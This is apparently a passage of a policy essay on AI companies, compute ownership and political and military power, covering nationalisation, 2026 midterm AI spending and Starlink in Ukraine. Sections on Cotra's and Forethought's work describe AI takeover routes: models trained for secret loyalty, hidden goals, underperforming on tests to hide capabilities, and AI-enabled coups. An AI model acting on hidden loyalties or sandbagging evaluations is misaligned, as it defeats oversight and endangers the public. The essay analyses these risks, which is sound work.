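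Some people on the left openly want the government to take over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be trusted with it. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to leaving advanced AI to the government and a few laboratories. He thinks that nobody, including the AI itself, should have "a monopoly on intelligence".

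A government stake differs from nationalisation because a minority shareholder can be outvoted. But the pressure on Nvidia's board came before the government owned any of the company, so formal ownership is a poor measure of control. The best protection against such pressure might be another block, Walzer's rule against using political power to control a company. People who fear nationalisation have as much reason to support that rule as Walzer does.

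A company that depends on the government doesn't always obey it, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models shows. A nationalised laboratory would have had much less room to refuse. Even a company that usually helps the government may resist over one issue, or after an election brings its opponents to power. This is a good argument against public ownership of every AI company, but it doesn't follow that private companies should be free to fund candidates.

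### When unequal influence does some good

Richard Arneson leans towards the view that equal political power has no value in itself, and that what matters is how well people's lives go, especially those of the worst off. On that view, private wealth may be useful when it helps challengers defeat incumbents who have tilted the rules in their favour, or helps a minority resist a permanent majority. Arneson points out that a rich backer can help an unknown candidate against a celebrity. He also warns that a governing party may denounce the rich as enemies of justice and entrench itself in power, whether or not it makes the country more equal.

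His most challenging example is an imaginary rich country where poorer citizens bear all the burdens of immigration and want to restrict it. The wealthy use their extra influence to keep the borders more open, which benefits people from much poorer countries. Someone who weighs everyone's welfare equally, inside and outside the country, has reason to approve of this use of influence, but someone who puts equal citizenship first has reason to object to it, even if she likes the resulting policy.

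Nothing ensures that compute owners will choose such causes. The same company might resist both a surveillance law that a frightened majority wanted and a tax that would pay for poor people's health care. Arneson accepts this, and would curb the influence of the rich wherever it held back policies that helped the poor. Courts and constitutional rights can also protect minorities, so they need not depend on a company taking their side.

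Defenders can answer that incumbents may control the courts too, and that any opposition with money is then better than none. This is a serious argument in countries where other checks are failing, although a government that controls the courts can probably also pressure a data centre's owner. It is a much weaker reason to reject donation limits in a country with independent judges and competitive elections.

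### Which blocks the arguments oppose

Nozick's theory of property comes closest to opposing every block. It rules out limits on donations and laws that force a company to serve the army, but it allows a ban on bribery because officials don't own their decisions. The free-speech argument protects publishing and advertising. It offers much less protection to a company that gives a campaign free computing time, and it has little bearing on military supply.

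Public choice theory gives reasons to expect companies to look for ways around blocks as long as the government has valuable favours to grant. It also gives reasons to prefer rules that leave officials little discretion, but none to reject blocks in principle. Arneson's approach is to judge each block by its results, so a donation limit could be justified in one country but not in another.

Friedman's argument is a reason not to shut private owners out of politics altogether, but it doesn't support leaving compute as concentrated as it is. He wanted governments to foster competition and thought that only competitive capitalism protects freedom. When five companies own most of the compute, his reasoning supports spreading it more widely. It is also compatible with some limits on political money. A company that could not donate to candidates could still publish its views, sue the government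 and refuse to build a surveillance system, and such a refusal may restrain a government more than a donation would.

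## The case that advanced AI makes power without any purchase

A ban on buying power applies only when someone sells it. A briber needs an official who will take the money, and the leader of a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders. Any of them can refuse or go to the police, and a court can punish those who agree. An owner of enough advanced AI might not need them. If its systems could win over voters, break into military networks or build weapons, the owner would be producing power without buying it from anyone, and the ban would not apply.

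### Power without a seller

Persuasion depends most on other people's consent, because voters can still say no. A cyberattack requires only a flaw in someone's software. Building weapons requires nobody's consent either, but it takes factories, materials and time.

Walzer's general rule would still condemn a company that governed people merely because it owned the best machines. The rule is harder to apply to persuasion, because an owner whose AI argued better than any politician might claim to have won power fairly, by persuading fellow citizens. Walzer could reply that politics consists of citizens persuading one another, and that a machine holding millions of private conversations does not count as that. Rawls's simpler answer is that citizens without such a machine would have had much less chance of influencing the result.

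Hacking an army's network or using force against a government is already a crime, whether or not anyone pays for it. But the police have always been helped by how many people such crimes require, because a plot that takes hundreds of people will probably include one who talks. If AI systems did the work, only three or four people might know about it, and the existing laws could fail for lack of witnesses.

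### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra sets out the argument in a few steps. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

Cotra starts with defence, where AI can already find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them fast enough. She expects auditors to need AI to catch AI-run fraud and each country's army to need it against the others, though an army that depends wholly on AI is still a forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that in December 2026, American security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. The eight included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so some of the companies with the strongest models were advising everyone else on defence.

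Relying on AI for defence is less dangerous while several companies offer systems of similar quality. Cotra worries that if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of months would mean a much larger lead in ability than it does now.

Suppose a rival is always three months behind the leader. At the pace of recent years, it lacks three months' worth of progress. If research at both companies goes ten times faster, the same lag amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The rival will reach the leader's current level in three months, but by then the leader will have advanced by another two and a half years' worth.

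Cotra argues that at some point every other AI system might be too weak to defend against the leading company's. If Anthropic were the leader, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. The police and the army would depend on one company, and Cotra describes two ways it could exploit that. It could sell the government AI that it had trained to serve the company's values or follow its chief executive's orders, which would be like filling the government with foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

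Cotra presents this as a serious possibility and says much depends on how fast AI improves once it can do the work of AI researchers. Rivals and governments have time to respond if each doubling of speed takes years, but they may not if it takes weeks.

### How much AI is speeding up research

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they had access to internal data and interviewed employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

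Cotra's first premise is that AI speeds up AI research, and this has now been observed in at least one company. The effect is still far too small to support her conclusion. At double speed, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate. Rivals can withstand a lead of that size, and it would not leave an army helpless. A speed-up of ten times or more is still only a forecast.

Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could, by default, increase further. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it had little confidence in that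 finding because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, Cotra's argument depends on the whole company speeding up, and that speedup would be much smaller because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

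Even the factor of two may be too high. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But several specialists had expected much less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts of next year's pace could easily be too high or too low.

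Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. The precaution is reasonable, but it also means the company believes it knows things that would help its rivals catch up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

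### How close the followers are

If one company were already pulling away, public comparisons should show some sign of it, but so far they show a close race. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in late November 2026 the leading companies' models were tied at 62 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, except when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ran at its most expensive setting. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that five models from Google, Meta and Anthropic were within 20 points at the top of the general ranking on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A 20-point lead on Arena means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Arena measures which answers people prefer, though, so a high ranking doesn't show that a model is good at breaking into a network.

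Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could give everyone else a further defence. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best publicly available closed model had reached the scores of leading open models. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model.

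A three-month lag is consistent with Cotra's argument, because she expects the lag to be short in calendar time. She claims that each month will come to contain more progress, so the gap in ability could grow every year even if the lag stayed at 93 days. Evidence that open models were catching up in ability would count more heavily against her, and there is a little. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports this along with Mozilla's estimate of the current lag, about 4.4 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and a trend in doubling times can change quickly.

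The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that in the first half of 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for a test whose questions they have seen. Real attacks are more like the private tests, since attackers don't disclose their plans in advance.

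All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. METR learned of three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 and was still keeping internal when the assessment came out. So holding back the best systems already happens, at least for a few months. The ordinary reasons, such as testing a model before selling it, are harmless, but the same delay would matter much more if research were ten times faster. Outsiders may also struggle to notice a growing gap, because the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

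People who download an open model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips. A defence ministry can easily afford that, but most citizens and small organisations can't. Open models therefore do more to protect a government from depending on one company than to protect citizens from their government.

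### Who would command the machines

Cotra says little about how a lead in AI would become control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this in detail for heads of state and military officials as well as company executives. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Their reluctance to break the law has been an important check on power, and the paper identifies three ways in which advanced AI could weaken that check.

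- A leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey him alone. During a crisis, for example, a president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and nobody might settle what they should do if his orders were illegal.
- An executive could train AI systems to serve him secretly while they appeared to serve their users. Those systems could build the same loyalty into their successors until some of them reached the army.
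- A few people could keep for themselves AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Forethought describes four routes to a coup using military AI. An army's autonomous weapons might be designed to obey one person, secretly obey someone outside the chain of command, or be seized by someone with superior hacking tools. These three routes require an army that has already handed much of its fighting to machines. The fourth, building a new force quickly and in secret, does not. AI could also provide better strategy and propaganda for an ordinary coup, or for an elected leader trying to remove the checks on his office. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out.

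These are forecasts, and Forethought says they require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. There is slightly more evidence for secret loyalty, because researchers have already made a crude version by training models to hide a goal until they can act on it. When Forethought wrote, such deception was easy to discover, and inserting it unnoticed into a major company's model would have been very difficult. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink once AI systems do most of the development work, because fewer colleagues would be watching and the company's tools might be better than the auditors'. It also expects detection to improve, and nobody yet knows whether detection or concealment will improve faster.

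Keeping companies out of politics would solve only part of the problem, because officials can use the same routes. A president who controlled the leading AI project would have the same opportunity as a chief executive, and would also have legal authority over the army. One reader of Cotra's essay commented that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would also concentrate power. Forethought would avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers made one necessary. It also counts a supplier's terms of service as a safeguard, because a government cannot rewrite them on its own. A company's veto over military uses is troubling when the army has no other supplier, but it could stop a coup led by officials.

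### Buildings, electricity and chips

Advanced AI runs on machines that governments can find. Soldiers could occupy a site like Amazon's in Indiana, and a grid operator could cut its power. The companies that rent computing to Anthropic and OpenAI could also switch off the machines. Cotra's scenario is harder to stop when one company owns both the leading model and the data centres, as Google might.

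Governments can also control an AI company through its suppliers, though more slowly. Only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could stop an AI company from getting more of those chips. But the AI company would keep the chips it already had, so an embargo would take years to weaken it and would be little use against a danger that develops in months.

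Seizing buildings works only if the government acts in time and can withstand the consequences. If the army's cyber-defences ran on the leading company's AI in the same data centres, switching those data centres off would expose the army to every other attacker, so a threat to do it would not be very convincing. The company could also copy its model to another country. A file about the size of Kimi K3's would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Occupying the largest sites would still greatly reduce the number of copies that could run at once, which matters because much of the danger comes from millions of AI systems working together.

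The government might not realise that it needed to act. Forethought warns that a small group could hide what its systems can do, even by having a model perform badly on tests. Weapons are harder to hide, and Forethought grants that raising a private army today is slow and visible enough that a government would notice and stop it. In its imagined case, a company openly builds factories and general-purpose robots as a profitable business. This would look like economic growth until the government tried to break up the company and it turned the factories and robots to making drones.

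Physical control would therefore give a government a strong answer today to a company that tried to defy it. This answer weakens as the government comes to rely on the company's systems and as robots take over manufacturing.

### Forcing a sale and shaping loyalty

Cotra doesn't rely on keeping several companies at the same level to prevent one from dominating, for two reasons. Companies in a tight race have less time to make sure AI stays under human control, and deliberately keeping rivals level would be difficult. Both points weaken the case for competition policy as the main way to disperse power, though a government can still benefit from having a second supplier.

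She proposes two rules instead. One would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. This reverses a blocked exchange, since the law would compel a sale. The rule would stop a company from keeping a decisive model to itself, but a buyer also needs chips to run the model. If the company runs a million copies and has only enough spare capacity to sell the defence ministry a thousand, the two have the same model but very unequal power. Concentrated ownership of compute would therefore matter even if every model were for sale, and the rule would have to cover computing capacity as well.

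Selling to anyone also means selling to criminals and hostile governments. Forethought proposes sorting abilities by how dangerous they are. It would share general intellectual work and political strategy widely, and give hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems. The public would have no access to weapons research, which several government bodies would oversee. Officials would have more to decide than under Cotra's rule, but few governments would let a company sell advanced weapons research to the public.

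Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. This deals directly with the double-agent problem, but the law may be least clear when it matters most, such as when a president and a court disagree about who can give an order. Forethought also points out that some dangerous steps, such as building in a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. And a machine that always obeyed the law would enforce tyrannical laws without the hesitation a human officer might feel.

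Forethought therefore adds that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should use AI from several independent developers. It also says that security inside an AI company should protect even against its most senior executives. Cotra's rules and most of these safeguards need someone outside the company to check compliance, which is itself difficult.

Another reader asked Cotra whether it would be better to avoid reaching the point where AI matches human researchers. That would keep a lead of months from growing into a lead of years and leave more time for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR was inside Anthropic at the time and found that the company was moving about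 twice as fast as before.

A government that wanted any of these rules would have to adopt them before it relied on the leading company's AI for its own defence, because after that it could hardly enforce them against the company.

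## How far control of AI has become political influence

Whether governments adopt such rules depends partly on how much influence AI companies already have over them. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure how much wealth shapes American policy, and they disagree more than the headlines suggest.

### Research on wealth and policy

The best-known study is "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002, estimated what share of people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles supported each proposal, and checked whether it took effect within four years. The adoption rate rose from about 18% when one in five of the affluent supported a proposal to about 45% when four in five did. The median citizen's opinion had no significant effect once Gilens and Page controlled for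 the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups.

Median-income and affluent citizens usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences affect policy. Their preferences correlate at 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the same pattern, in which the median citizen's real effect was about half that of the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, Gilens and Page's method found essentially no effect for the median citizen.

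Bashir also examined the 185 proposals on which the two groups took opposite sides. The middle group got its way on 47% of them, which suggests that the affluent had a modest edge. Two-thirds of all the proposals failed, and in these disputes the middle group was more often the one that opposed change, so it would probably have won more than half of them if neither group had an advantage.

Gilens's earlier work considered only proposals where one group's support exceeded another's by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this choice could hide influence that ordinary citizens had. A commenter on Andrew Gelman's 2026 blog post about the article gave an example. Suppose policymakers give rich and poor equal weight. One proposal has the support of 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich,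 and another has the reverse. Both average 50%, so they are equally likely to pass. Someone who looked only at those two proposals would see that support among the poor made no difference and wrongly conclude that policymakers ignored the poor.

When Enns used all the proposals and treated the public as one group, public opinion predicted policy about as well as the positions of business groups did. This suggests that ordinary voters matter, but it is little evidence about the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Enns thinks the super-rich probably do have undue influence, but that these surveys cannot measure it.

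Research on donations addresses more directly what a company can buy. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three out of four cases, contributions from political action committees (PACs) either had no significant effect on legislators' votes or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Their own analysis used 0-to-100 scores of how often House members voted with the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed the score by at most two points, while a change in the member's party changed it by more than 30. The effect of donations disappeared when they accounted for each legislator's usual voting record.

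Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used share prices and data on 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010 to test whether corporate donations buy favours. If they do, a company's shares should rise when its candidate wins a very close race, because investors could not have counted on the victory. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports an average rise of 0.05%, too small to distinguish from chance.

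The median company in that study gave only $3,750 per election cycle, so the results are a poor guide to what $50 million might do. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, donors have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, which may campaign for or against candidates but not coordinate with them. Studies of recorded votes also miss a donor's influence over which bills reach a vote.

### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

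Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-specific campaigning. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a single set of light federal rules to replace state laws. Its largest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The group's nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

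The rival network, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that one of the network's organisations, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta started its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to oppose state regulation of AI.

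The supporters of regulation spent more. NDTV Profit's post-election article *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First spent, by its own count, more than $63 million, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with at least 41 of its 48 candidates winning and two races still uncalled.

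Adding together the accounts of a network's committees would inflate such totals, because money the committees pass to each other would be counted twice. Leading the Future's main committee, for example, paid out $52.16 million up to 14 October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026).

Elon Musk spent far more than both networks combined. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts his total at more than $445 million, and El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) gives a higher figure because it includes state political groups. Nearly half went to one Senate race in Texas, where his candidate lost 55.1% to 43%. Musk was trying to keep Congress Republican, and AI policy was at most one of his reasons.

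### The contest over Alex Bores

The two networks fought each other most directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and groups favouring regulation spent $19 million to help him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). NDTV Profit attributes $15 million of the support to Public First itself.

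Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future may not have decided the result, since Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores had been well behind the leaders when the network first attacked him. Weigel thought at the time that the attention had helped Bores's campaign (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025).

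Leading the Future did not get a congressman who shared its views, either. Lasher promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores and told both AI camps that he would not take direction from them. The campaign also cost the network donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

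The race offers some support for the view that private fortunes can check one another. Without Anthropic's money, Bores would have had much less help against an $8 million campaign. But all three sides relied on very rich backers. A Manhattan voter who distrusted both AI companies still had to hope that a billionaire would back her candidate. Rawls's complaint about unequal influence applies even when the billionaires disagree.

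### Win rates and influence

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 does not by itself show that the network influenced voters. The record would be impressive if the races had been close, but its candidates could have won as many without its help. For example, if 40 of them had a 95% chance of winning without it and the other eight had a 40% chance, they would be expected to win 38 and about three seats respectively, or about 41 in total.

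The network likewise spent most of its money on candidates who were already likely to win, and most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to WIRED's findings as summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports The Intercept's late-October calculation that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. CBS News' *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms. It didn't pay off* (2026) cites a study of thousands of House races since 2000 that found a link between campaign money and winning, but donors also prefer to give to candidates who look likely to win, which makes the link hard to interpret.

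The defeats are hard to interpret too. Two AI-linked committees spent a combined $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Democrats did well across the country, and Graham might have lost by more without the money. Measuring its effect would require comparing her with similar Republicans who received none.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that PAC spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Winning seats may therefore not have been the main purpose. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacking Bores might drop her own AI bill, an effect that would not show up in election results. Giving money to a safe candidate may also gain the donor access later. Such influence would be useful to Leading the Future because its supporters can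 gain a good deal just by delaying federal legislation, which has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

There is little sign yet that the network's candidates feel bound to it. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The winners' votes on AI bills in 2027 will be better evidence of the network's influence than the number of its candidates who won.

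### Money from AI and control of compute

Most of these donations came from people who had grown rich through technology, and donating that wealth is different from using control of compute to gain power. The table lists each main donor's political spending and position in the compute market.

| Donor | Position in the compute market | Political money, 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | His company SpaceXAI owns most of the compute it uses | More than $445 million, mainly for Republicans |
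| Meta | Owns large amounts of compute | Its own super PAC, aimed partly at state AI rules |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | He is president of OpenAI, which rents most of its compute | $50 million, mainly for Republicans |
| Anthropic | Rents most of its compute | $40 million to Public First Action |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors in AI companies | $116 million, mainly for Republicans |

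*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives the totals for the Brockmans and for Andreessen and Horowitz, which include more than their gifts to Leading the Future. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the world's compute, do not appear among the main donors to either network. How much a donor spent on politics had little to do with how many chips it owned.

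The cryptocurrency industry controls no frontier compute, but its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the same elections, more than both AI networks together. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods and hired one of its former spokesmen. If an industry that owns few AI chips can spend more in the same way, the AI networks' spending is an ordinary use of wealth to gain influence. A law aimed specifically at compute owners would then miss most of that spending, including all of Andreessen's and Horowitz's.

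Compute might still matter indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic needed huge amounts of it to become so valuable, and some of that value has gone into politics. But they also needed their researchers and their investors' money. Donors use compute itself only when they donate computing time, or when a politician gives in because she needs their machines.

### Drafting laws

Companies can influence a law without helping anyone get elected. In autumn 2026 Anthropic circulated a confidential AI bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would have required the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe before blocking it. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was too imprecise and promised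 to rewrite it.

Okun would have allowed lobbyists to offer evidence and arguments, and a draft bill is a form of argument that legislators can easily use. Legislators who know little about AI may reasonably want to see how an expert would write the rules. But whoever writes the first draft settles questions that others must then reopen, and outsiders can't object to a draft they haven't seen. Publishing the draft removed much of that advantage because critics could respond before Congress had adopted anything.

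Anthropic's expertise gave it an opening here, as Stevens and colleagues' account of digital power would suggest. It would have known as much about its models even if the government had owned every chip it used. The draft also makes the midterm rivalry look less reassuring. Anthropic had provided half of Public First Action's funds, while its opponents campaigned for federal rules that would replace state ones. Yet Anthropic's own draft also moved toward overriding at least some state laws. Companies that fight over candidates may still agree on parts of the law they want, and then nobody with comparable money argues for the other side.

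### Dependence on investment

Structural power is more closely tied to compute than donations are, because data centres account for so much of the investment in AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's technology adviser, warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could spur a recession. A government that believes this has a reason to avoid rules that would slow data-centre construction.

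Sacks's warning is weak evidence that dependence changed policy. Trump supported the industry for other reasons too, including competition with China. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies described Sacks as a representative of Big Tech, and someone in that position might talk of recession to defend a policy he already wanted. A government dropping a planned rule for fear of losing data centres would be stronger evidence. Fear of a collapse can also turn officials against the industry. A few days before the midterms, progressives in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom ended.

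The legal scholar Julie Cohen describes power that doesn't depend on donations. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, she argues that a few very rich men have unusual control over the largest technology companies. Part of their power comes from company law, which can let a founder keep control after selling most of the shares. Another part comes from running systems that millions or billions of people cannot avoid. She thinks the usual tools of economic regulation have little effect on this power.

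Campaign finance rules would have even less effect on it. They cover gifts and spending meant to influence elections, but the owner of an indispensable system can affect what a government does by changing prices, terms or access. Compute fits Cohen's description only where ministries and businesses cannot move their work elsewhere.

Cohen also argues that these men want to reorganise the state to suit themselves, not simply shrink it, because much of their wealth depends on government staying strong and rich. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk led for part of 2025 after spending about $290 million on the 2024 elections. This sequence doesn't prove that the money got him the post, since Trump may have wanted him for other reasons. If it did, it was the purchase of public office that Walzer wanted to block. Such spending is also unreliable, as Musk spent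 considerably more in 2026 and his party lost both chambers.

Cohen's account explains why some influence would survive a ban on political money, but it remains largely a theory. It doesn't measure how often officials give way to the owners of infrastructure, or separate that pressure from officials' other reasons for favouring the industry. It also groups together different kinds of company. A payment system or social network that people use every day may be harder to leave than a cloud provider. Much of the power she describes also belongs to individual founders, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could keep theirs under any chief executive.

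### Votes against data centres

Voters limited this kind of power in November 2026. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. CNBC separately counted 41 local measures in ten states and found that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. HR NEWS attributes the opposition more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI.

The results count against a simple version of the argument from dependence, in which the promise of investment reliably governs politics. That promise should have worked best in towns that could expect construction jobs and tax revenue, but their residents considered the drawbacks of a data centre and mostly said no. In Texas and Ohio, two centres of the building boom, candidates also won statewide by appealing to the same discontent. Gina Hinojosa defeated the Texas governor, to whom Musk had given $5 million, and Sherrod Brown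 regained a Senate seat in Ohio although the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against him.

Local votes are less of a threat to companies that can build elsewhere. A town's refusal may send the project to a place with weaker opposition, and competition between places gives a mobile investor leverage. National officials also face different incentives from local voters. Residents near a site bear the noise and higher bills, while a president is more likely to be blamed if investment collapses across the country. The industry can therefore lose local votes and still get much of what it wants in Washington.

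A town has the most power over a data centre before construction begins, when it can refuse permission with little harm to itself. Once the data centre is running, the town may rely on its taxes and other people on its services, so closing it would hurt them as well as the owner. The ballot measures mainly restrict new building, and give voters no say over which models run in existing data centres or which governments and armies come to depend on them.

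## How far control of AI infrastructure has become military power

Armies rent computing power and buy satellite links and AI models from private companies. A company can gain power over a war through this trade in four ways. It can supply an army that comes to depend on it, set terms for how the army uses its products, cut off the service, or command armed force itself. Recent wars provide examples of the first three. No AI company commands an army, so the best evidence about the fourth comes from the East India Company, which used its own army to conquer much of India.

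### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, though a satellite internet network rather than AI compute, is the clearest recent case of an army relying on one company's infrastructure. Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, for help on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian soldiers were soon using them to fly drones and direct artillery, and no other company had a comparable network.

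In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to the waters around Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused because he feared a nuclear response. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk first said he had switched off a working service, but Isaacson corrected this after Musk said SpaceX had never activated coverage there. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage cut over part of the Kherson front later in September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

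Even by Musk's own account, a businessman decided whether an attack could go ahead. He may have judged the nuclear risk well, but Ukraine had no way to overrule him and no other network to use. The American government responded by paying for Starlink in Ukraine, which the Pentagon confirmed in June 2023. This gave the government a contract to enforce, whereas the service had previously been partly donated.

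That gave Washington some of the leverage, but Ukraine remained dependent. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* cites reports that the United States used Ukraine's need for Starlink as leverage in negotiations, and quotes Musk as saying Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. He also said he would not do so. In February 2026 the same control helped Ukraine when SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry restricted service to approved terminals, cutting off many that Russian troops had been using.

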